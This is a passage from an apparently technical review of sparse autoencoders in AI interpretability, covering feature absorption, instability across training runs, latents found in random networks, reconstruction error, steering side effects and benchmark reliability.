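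A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with a similar number of latents, so the larger dictionary's units are partly mixtures of the smaller one's.

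"Not atomic" therefore means that a few more general directions add up to approximately the latent's direction, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A famous German scientist whose name starts with E could also be the immunologist Paul Ehrlich, and some of what distinguishes him from Einstein may lie in the other 45%. The result also doesn't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from these pieces. A later layer could respond to the whole direction, for instance to recall relativity, and then "Einstein" would be a sensible unit for describing that step.

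### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, which the compass latents illustrated, can be fairly harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Together, the two still cover words starting with that letter.

Chanin and colleagues also found a worse kind of splitting, which they call feature absorption. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B fires on words that start with S, but not on "short". A second latent fires on "short" in its various forms, and its direction includes a little of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the second latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of that latent's direction, removing the latent had no significant effect, so the model was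 using that part. The comma latent that took over "punctuation" was also an example of absorption.

The SAE's training objective rewards merging features that occur together. Suppose a layer represents "animal" and "dog" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active at strength 1 whenever a text is about a dog. Two separate latents rebuild the vector exactly, each with an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty counts a total of 2. A single latent with a length-1 direction along animal + dog also rebuilds it exactly, but with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41.

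The "animal" latent then has to be inactive on dogs, or it would add "animal" a second time. It can do this by reading along animal − dog, which gives 1 for a cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog. The SAE can reach this solution gradually, because each step towards it lowers the penalty. The table shows what happens on a dog text as the dog latent takes over a growing share of "animal".

| Share of "animal" in the dog latent | Activation of "animal" latent | Activation of "dog" latent | Total |
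|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| All | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Reconstruction is perfect in every row, so merging lowers the penalty without adding any error, and weakening the penalty doesn't remove the incentive to merge. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the penalty falls from 2 to 1. They let the merged direction be longer than 1, which makes the reduction larger, but the penalty still falls when every direction has length 1. TopK SAEs have the same problem, because merging frees one of the k places for something else.

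The sparser code leaves the "animal" latent off on exactly the inputs that are about dogs. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the general feature was active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The general latent failed to fire on any of that 5%, which was a fifth of the inputs where it should have fired. When they made the same features independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was only partial, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

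"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The test covers only first letters, and it probably underestimates the problem, since it counts a case only when a single latent has clearly taken over. Someone who relies on a latent to detect deception would see it fire on many deceptive texts and not know that it misses the kinds a narrower latent has absorbed.

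### When a sparse code has one answer

Suppose first that we know the directions and need to find only the activations. If two different codes, each with at most k active features, gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. So if no 2k directions can cancel out in this way, each vector has at most one such code.

The five directions in the pentagon satisfy this for k = 1, because no two of them lie on the same line. They fail for k = 2, because four directions in a plane can always cancel. This is why features 1 and 3 together looked the same as feature 2. In d dimensions, more than d directions can always cancel, so the guarantee cannot hold for k above d/2, and it can fail at much smaller k.

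An SAE also has to find the directions, which requires features to occur in varied combinations. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", the data contain no example of "dog" alone. The sparsest code then merges the two, so training for sparsity favors it over the code a person would call correct.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, study whether latents can pick out a given concept at all. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If cold, mild and hot weather lie along a line at 0, 5 and 10, no single latent fires only for mild weather, but a latent that fires above 3 and another that fires below 7 are both active only for mild weather. For some concepts, no finite combination of latents works. These results concern what an SAE could represent, which training may not find.

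Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two runs must agree if they minimise the same objective, see enough data and come close to the best possible loss, and if all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. The last condition assumes most of what we would like to know. Still, the theorem is useful because it separates two reasons for disagreement. Training may have stopped at different poor solutions, or the best solutions may differ.

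Paulo and Belrose attribute differences between runs to the shape of the loss function, which has many places where training can settle. More training helps, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

They built an artificial example of the other cause, with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs trained from different starts found the 80 almost every time, but each of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The cancelling argument predicts this, because any three directions in a plane can cancel out, so the guarantee is lost once two of them are active together. The runs still found the same plane but divided it up differently.

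Something similar holds in GPT-2, where the unstable latents from one run occupy much the same part of activation space as those from another, although the individual directions differ. That part is large, covering around 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length there. The GPT-2 case is much less clean than a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable latent.

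### Repairs

The simplest way to make latents more reproducible is to train on more data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million. For a BatchTopK SAE, the share of latents that closely matched the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. Good reconstruction is therefore almost no evidence that the latents are reproducible. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

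These figures may even be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Google DeepMind's team also told Paulo and Belrose that it used a single seed for all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection, so matches between those dictionaries are weaker evidence that repeated extractions find the same features than they appear to be.

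A shared start also undermines archetypal SAEs, the best-known attempt to build in stability. These SAEs require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of reference points taken from the data, and their designers reported much more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run began from the same reference points, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. When they gave archetypal SAEs random starts on Pythia 160M, the runs converged only to an average distance of about 0.35 (1 minus the cosine similarity), compared with 0.17 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

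A second problem with the measurement is that if all activations share a large average, every direction near the data looks similar. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. In Pythia, subtracting the average reduced the typical similarity between reference points from 0.36 to almost zero.

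Matryoshka SAEs, the nested design described earlier, target absorption more directly. Suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains "animal" but not "dog". On a dog text, this dictionary's squared error is 1 if the "animal" latent fires and 2 if it is inactive, because it then reconstructs nothing. Absorption therefore raises the error here, and the active place it frees has to reduce the error elsewhere by more. This explains why the general latent stayed on in the earlier test on artificial data. It is less clear whether nesting also makes the latents reproducible. HierarchicalTopK, a related design, nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary's size. In the table above, it has far more stable latents than TopK with the same number active, but explains 1.6 percentage points less of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work in which ordering the latents made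 them more consistent.

Their own fix is to pool the latents from several runs, remove the duplicates and initialise a new SAE with those that reappear most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Unlike the archetypal result, this one is based on latents that separate runs had learned independently. But the method requires training several SAEs to produce one, and the further training moved some latents back towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that some unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

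### Features shared across models

If features reflect something general about language, separately trained models should share them. Each model has its own coordinates, so researchers can't compare directions across two models as they do across two SAEs trained on the same model. Instead, they can run both models on the same text, pair latents that fire on the same tokens, and test whether latents close together in one model have partners close together in the other.

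A 2024 study by Lan and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even in different language models. Another study, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, identifies corresponding latents across model architectures. Similarly, when only the seed differs, the overall arrangement of latents agrees better than the individual latents do. These results are encouraging for the idea that models organise concepts alike, but they give much weaker support to any particular list of units.

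### Maps at different scales

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided further. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. In their classification tests, no size was best on every dataset. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a small or a large dictionary is correct.

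The comparison to maps of different scales fits feature splitting well. It doesn't excuse absorption, because a list of animals that omits dogs is incomplete rather than less detailed. It also doesn't explain why two dictionaries of the same size differ, since those are maps at the same scale. The best defence there is that the latents that differ are mostly minor ones, at least in GPT-2.

Someone who wants to edit a model needs to know whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its partner from another run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and finds that the share of pairs with matching effects rises from layer 6 to layer 11. It proposes that studies report this share alongside the number of pairs with similar directions. Latents with similar directions can have different effects when removed,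 because a cosine of 0.7 is only a partial match and later layers may respond mainly to the part that differs.

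## Do extracted features show the model's computation or the structure of its data?

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer can agree largely because they learned from the same text. Text itself is sparse, in that most passages don't contain Arabic letters or cite the US Supreme Court, and the ones that do have a lot in common. A dictionary could learn readable latents for such regularities from the activations even if the network only passed them along.

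An untrained network can preserve sparse features of its input. Suppose x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are directions, z₁ is the strength of "Arabic" and z₂ is the strength of "legal". Multiplying x by a weight matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂). The directions change, but the strengths stay the same, and so does their sparsity, even if W is random. An SAE can still find the new directions unless W makes them too similar.

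A latent can reflect the data and also take part in the computation, because a model that predicts text has to represent the text's structure to use it. The worry is about latents that reflect the data without taking part in the computation.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained weights, and others had Pythia's weights from before training. As a control that should fail, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated.

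A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, labels from the trained and random networks did about equally well, while those from the noise control were close to chance. Explained variance didn't clearly separate trained from random networks either. In the smallest models, however, the random networks scored lower.

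The number of different tokens that a latent responds to was more informative. Heap and colleagues measured it with entropy, which is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise. Many latents in random networks therefore detected only one or a few tokens, which also largely explained the high label scores of Bricken and colleagues' random transformer. The two kinds of network also differ in reproducibility, since SAEs on a random GPT-2 had hardly any stable latents.

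Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. Text may already be sparse in the way that superposition requires, and random layers may preserve this, or random layers may add sparse structure of their own. They found some support for both in small experiments. Word vectors became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random two-layer MLP, and even pure noise came out looking fairly sparse. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

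In chess, by contrast, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one, according to work by Karvonen and others that Heap and colleagues cite. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, so it doesn't automatically appear in a random network's features. This fits the idea that much of the readability in random language networks comes from the language itself.

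A high average label score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues note that their result doesn't show that the latents of trained networks are meaningless.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the opposite control, with a real network and a partly random dictionary. One version fixed the directions that the latents write at their random starting values, and another did the same for the directions they read. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the writing directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more.

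The researchers trained these on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each. They measured both reconstruction and causal editing. For example, the editing test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The table shows variance explained for JumpReLU SAEs and editing scores for BatchTopK SAEs.

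| Dictionary | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen writing directions | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen writing directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen reading directions | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs rests mostly on the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so one that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The fully frozen versions are the fairer test of randomness, and they did clearly worse on both measures.

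Still, an editing score of about 0.6 with random writing directions is a concern. The test trains a mask to choose which of the 73,728 latents to swap, and with so many available, a good selection can account for much of the score. A successful edit shows that the chosen set of latents affects the model, but it is weaker evidence that each latent is a natural part of the model. Probing has the same problem. At one sparsity level, the best single latent from the dictionary with frozen writing directions classified texts as well as the best one from the trained dictionary (both scored 0.70).

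### What the reconstruction leaves out

A common score for a whole dictionary compares how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations with how much it rises when zeros replace them. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstructions and would rise to 12 with zeros, the SAE has "recovered" 98% of the loss. This percentage overstates the SAE's quality because zeros damage the model's predictions so badly. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

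Interpretability researchers use the term "dark matter" for the SAE's error, the part of an activation vector that it fails to explain. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tried to predict this error from the original activation vector with a linear map, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, whereas it would have failed if the error were random noise. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the error even better, with an R² of 0.7 to 0.95 in most cases. Tokens that were hard for small SAEs were also hard for large ones.

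They think the predictable part contains features the SAE has not yet learned, because this part shrinks as dictionaries get wider. The unpredictable part did not shrink in the middle layers of the Gemma models. Suppose a narrow SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the linear map predicts half of that, leaving 10%. A wider SAE might leave only 15% unexplained, but the map would then predict a third of it, again leaving 10%. If the trend continues, training wider dictionaries at the same sparsity won't remove the unpredictable part.

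Nobody knows what the unpredictable part of the SAE error consists of. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. Those trained on the unpredictable part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents, which suggests that this part contains fewer sparse linear features. It still affects the model's predictions, since each part of the error raised the loss in proportion to its size. A slower, more careful search for the latent activations barely reduced the unpredictable part, while predicting it from the outputs of earlier layers' SAEs reduced it more.

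The SAE's reconstruction error also complicates experiments on single latents. Suppose the loss on some text is 2.0 in the original model, 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction, and 2.25 when one latent is also set to zero. The latent's effect is 0.05, but comparing the edited run with the original model would give 0.25. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this mistake by using an unedited reconstruction as the baseline. Subtracting only the latent's own contribution, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script, also avoids it.

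### Removing and amplifying a latent

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is strong evidence that amplifying a latent can have the effect its label suggests, but the researchers had picked a striking example. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how well the method works on other examples, using Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer.

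A latent at layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" largely matched its label. It fired on "coffee" and "espresso" and on their German and Japanese equivalents, but missed words such as "portafilter" and "crema". Amplifying it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Suppressing it changed the completion of a sentence about a Swedish breakfast from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

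Another latent, at layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral that ended with "lowered the", the model continued with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Similarly, a latent labelled as referring to Morocco fires on "mor". One labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fires on exposure in photography, and suppressing it affected both kinds of text.

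In these cases the intervention's effect matched what the latent fires on and contradicted its label. The latents seem to be good units for "coff" and "exposure" that the automatic labeller described wrongly. Someone who used the layer 29 latent to keep a model from discussing coffee would only later discover that it also affected text about funerals. A label therefore needs a test on near misses such as "coffin", just as the label for the "stop" latent needed one on "bus stop".

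Ronge and colleagues also found steering fragile. The strength they needed ranged from 2 to 20, depending on the latent. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers often had little effect. They chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so we can't infer from the study what share of latents have an effect that matches their label.

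A latent can also match a concept well without showing any effect on the model's output. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the right latent for a given concept. For Portuguese, four agents chose latents whose activations tracked the language, but adding the latents' directions to the model's activations produced no Portuguese in any of six test answers. One explanation is that these latents respond to the language of the input, while others control the language of the output. The directions may also have been added too weakly, so this result doesn't prove that the model ignores these latents.

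Steering can change things besides its target. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tested whether simple statistics about a latent, collected before any intervention, can predict how far the effects of steering will spread. They predicted this to some extent in four combinations of model and SAE, and did better than the latent's firing frequency or strength alone. The evidence was weakest for Gemma 2 2B, and the useful statistics differed between models. The study measured side effects through the latents of another SAE later in the network, so it would miss any effects that SAE failed to reconstruct.

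Removing a latent can also have a misleadingly small effect, because other parts of the network may compensate. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed attention heads from a transformer and later parts of the network partly compensated, by amounts that varied from input to input. They compare this with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers, so neither result alone is enough to establish what the region does. Likewise, a latent may still have a function even if removing it changes nothing, as was the case for the six neurons that follow "an".

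### Checking a replacement model against the original

An attribution graph describes a substitute model, in which a transcoder has replaced the MLPs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the substitute to a model organism, such as a fruit fly that biologists study to learn about other animals. In both cases, findings carry over only if the thing studied resembles its target in the relevant respects.

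Researchers therefore test the graph on the original model. In the best-known example, the graph shows transcoder latents for Texas contributing to the answer "Austin", the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced these latents with those for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented the model's computation, the answer would probably not have changed to "Sacramento". Running the same test on the substitute would prove little, because the graph describes the substitute and will agree with it by construction.

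*DifFRACT* (2026) applies this test to an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. For 86 target latents, it compares the influence that the graph predicts for an earlier latent with the effect of removing that latent from the original model. The two agreed about as well as Ameisen and colleagues reported for a related test on a language model. This result is compatible with the weak match between Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, because removing a whole latent is a large change and researchers usually test only the influential latents.

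A substitute can also stop matching the model when the model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses two scores to measure how well a cross-layer transcoder still worked after researchers edited the underlying model's weights to change one fact. The completeness score is roughly the share of each step's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than from errors that the transcoder can't explain. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that gets from the prompt to the output without passing through any errors. If errors supply 10% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.9, but over three steps only 0.9³, or 73%, of the influence avoids them.

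Over 20 trials, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither moved much on prompts about related, unedited facts. Further training of the transcoder on general text from a wiki did not repair the damage. The transcoder had learned the old computation, so the new one ended up mostly in the error terms. Anyone using a dictionary to monitor a model would have to recheck the dictionary after every change to the weights, and a high completeness score could hide the problem.

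### Tests with known answers

Researchers can make artificial activations from a known list of features and check whether an SAE recovers them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the right number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about 67% of the variance.

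When some features were far rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of them. The other three designs recovered only the 7–9% mentioned earlier, nearly all of it among the most common features. The test is demanding because, by an estimate from compressed sensing, identifying which 20 of 3,200 features are active takes about 100 measurements times a constant, and the layer had only 100 dimensions. But TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the directions could be recovered.

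*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and most were arranged in trees, so that a feature such as "dog" could fire only when "animal" did. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs trained on real models also have fewer latents than there are true features.

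The researchers scored each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best, using F1, which is high only if the latent misses few occurrences and raises few false alarms. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. Allowing more latents to be active reduced misses but increased false alarms. The gap between SAEs and logistic regression resembles the poor performance of SAE probes on real classification tasks. Nonlinear features can't explain the gap here, because the researchers had made the features linear.

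Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active latents one at a time, had good reconstruction but poor latents. When the features overlapped more, their reconstruction improved but their latents got worse, so they were using the overlap to reconstruct the data without learning the features. The two studies found different designs to be best, probably in part because Matryoshka SAEs are well suited to features arranged in trees.

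Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence that a design will work, because real networks may have curved features or other properties that nobody thought to include.

Known answers can also be used to check the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. Two of them remove latents and measure the effect. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then removes the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that other classifiers still work.

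The bias test and Targeted Probe Perturbation both failed. When they removed 500 latents, their scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better. On artificial data, the bias test ranked SAEs in roughly the wrong order when it removed many latents. With 50 latents removed, the average score on Targeted Probe Perturbation was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for us to distinguish them from a single run of each. Both tests intervene on latents, but they measure the effect on a classifier instead of on the model's own output.

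The most reliable score in the audit came from the 113 classification tasks, which are correlational. The editing test with Paris and Tokyo gave nearly the same overall score each time Chanin repeated it, but the random dictionaries had also done fairly well on it. He couldn't check this test on artificial data because it requires editing a real language model.

### Controls for a claim about a latent

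Joshi and colleagues put SAE training and automatic labels on the lowest, correlational rung of the causal ladder. Reconstruction and agreement between training runs belong there too. The Sacramento answer and the "casket" completion are causal evidence, because the researchers changed a latent and the original model's output changed as predicted. The controls a researcher needs depend on how strong a claim they want to make.

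| Claim about the coffee latent | Evidence | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| It fires on coffee | Its label predicts where it fires on new text | Near misses such as "coffin", weak activations, and latents from a network with random weights |
| Changing it changes what the model writes about coffee | Edits in the original model | An unedited reconstruction as the baseline, other directions of the same size, several strengths, and a check for side effects |
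| It is the part that the model uses for coffee | Edits with predicted effects on intermediate steps as well as on the answer | Latents from other training runs and from frozen dictionaries, neurons, and a test for parts that compensate |

Few published claims have passed all the controls in the last row. Hu and colleagues explain that the test in that row needs intermediate steps because many accounts of what a component does predict the same change in the final answer. A researcher should therefore predict which later quantities will change and which will stay the same.

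The choice of comparison directions also matters. In 2024 Gurnee found that SAE errors damaged a model's predictions more than random vectors of the same length did, which suggested a flaw in the SAEs. Engels and colleagues cite later work in which this gap disappeared when the comparison vectors pointed along the difference between two real activations. In a large space, a model's activations vary little along most random directions, so random vectors are an easy baseline to beat. A latent should therefore also have to beat directions taken from real activations.
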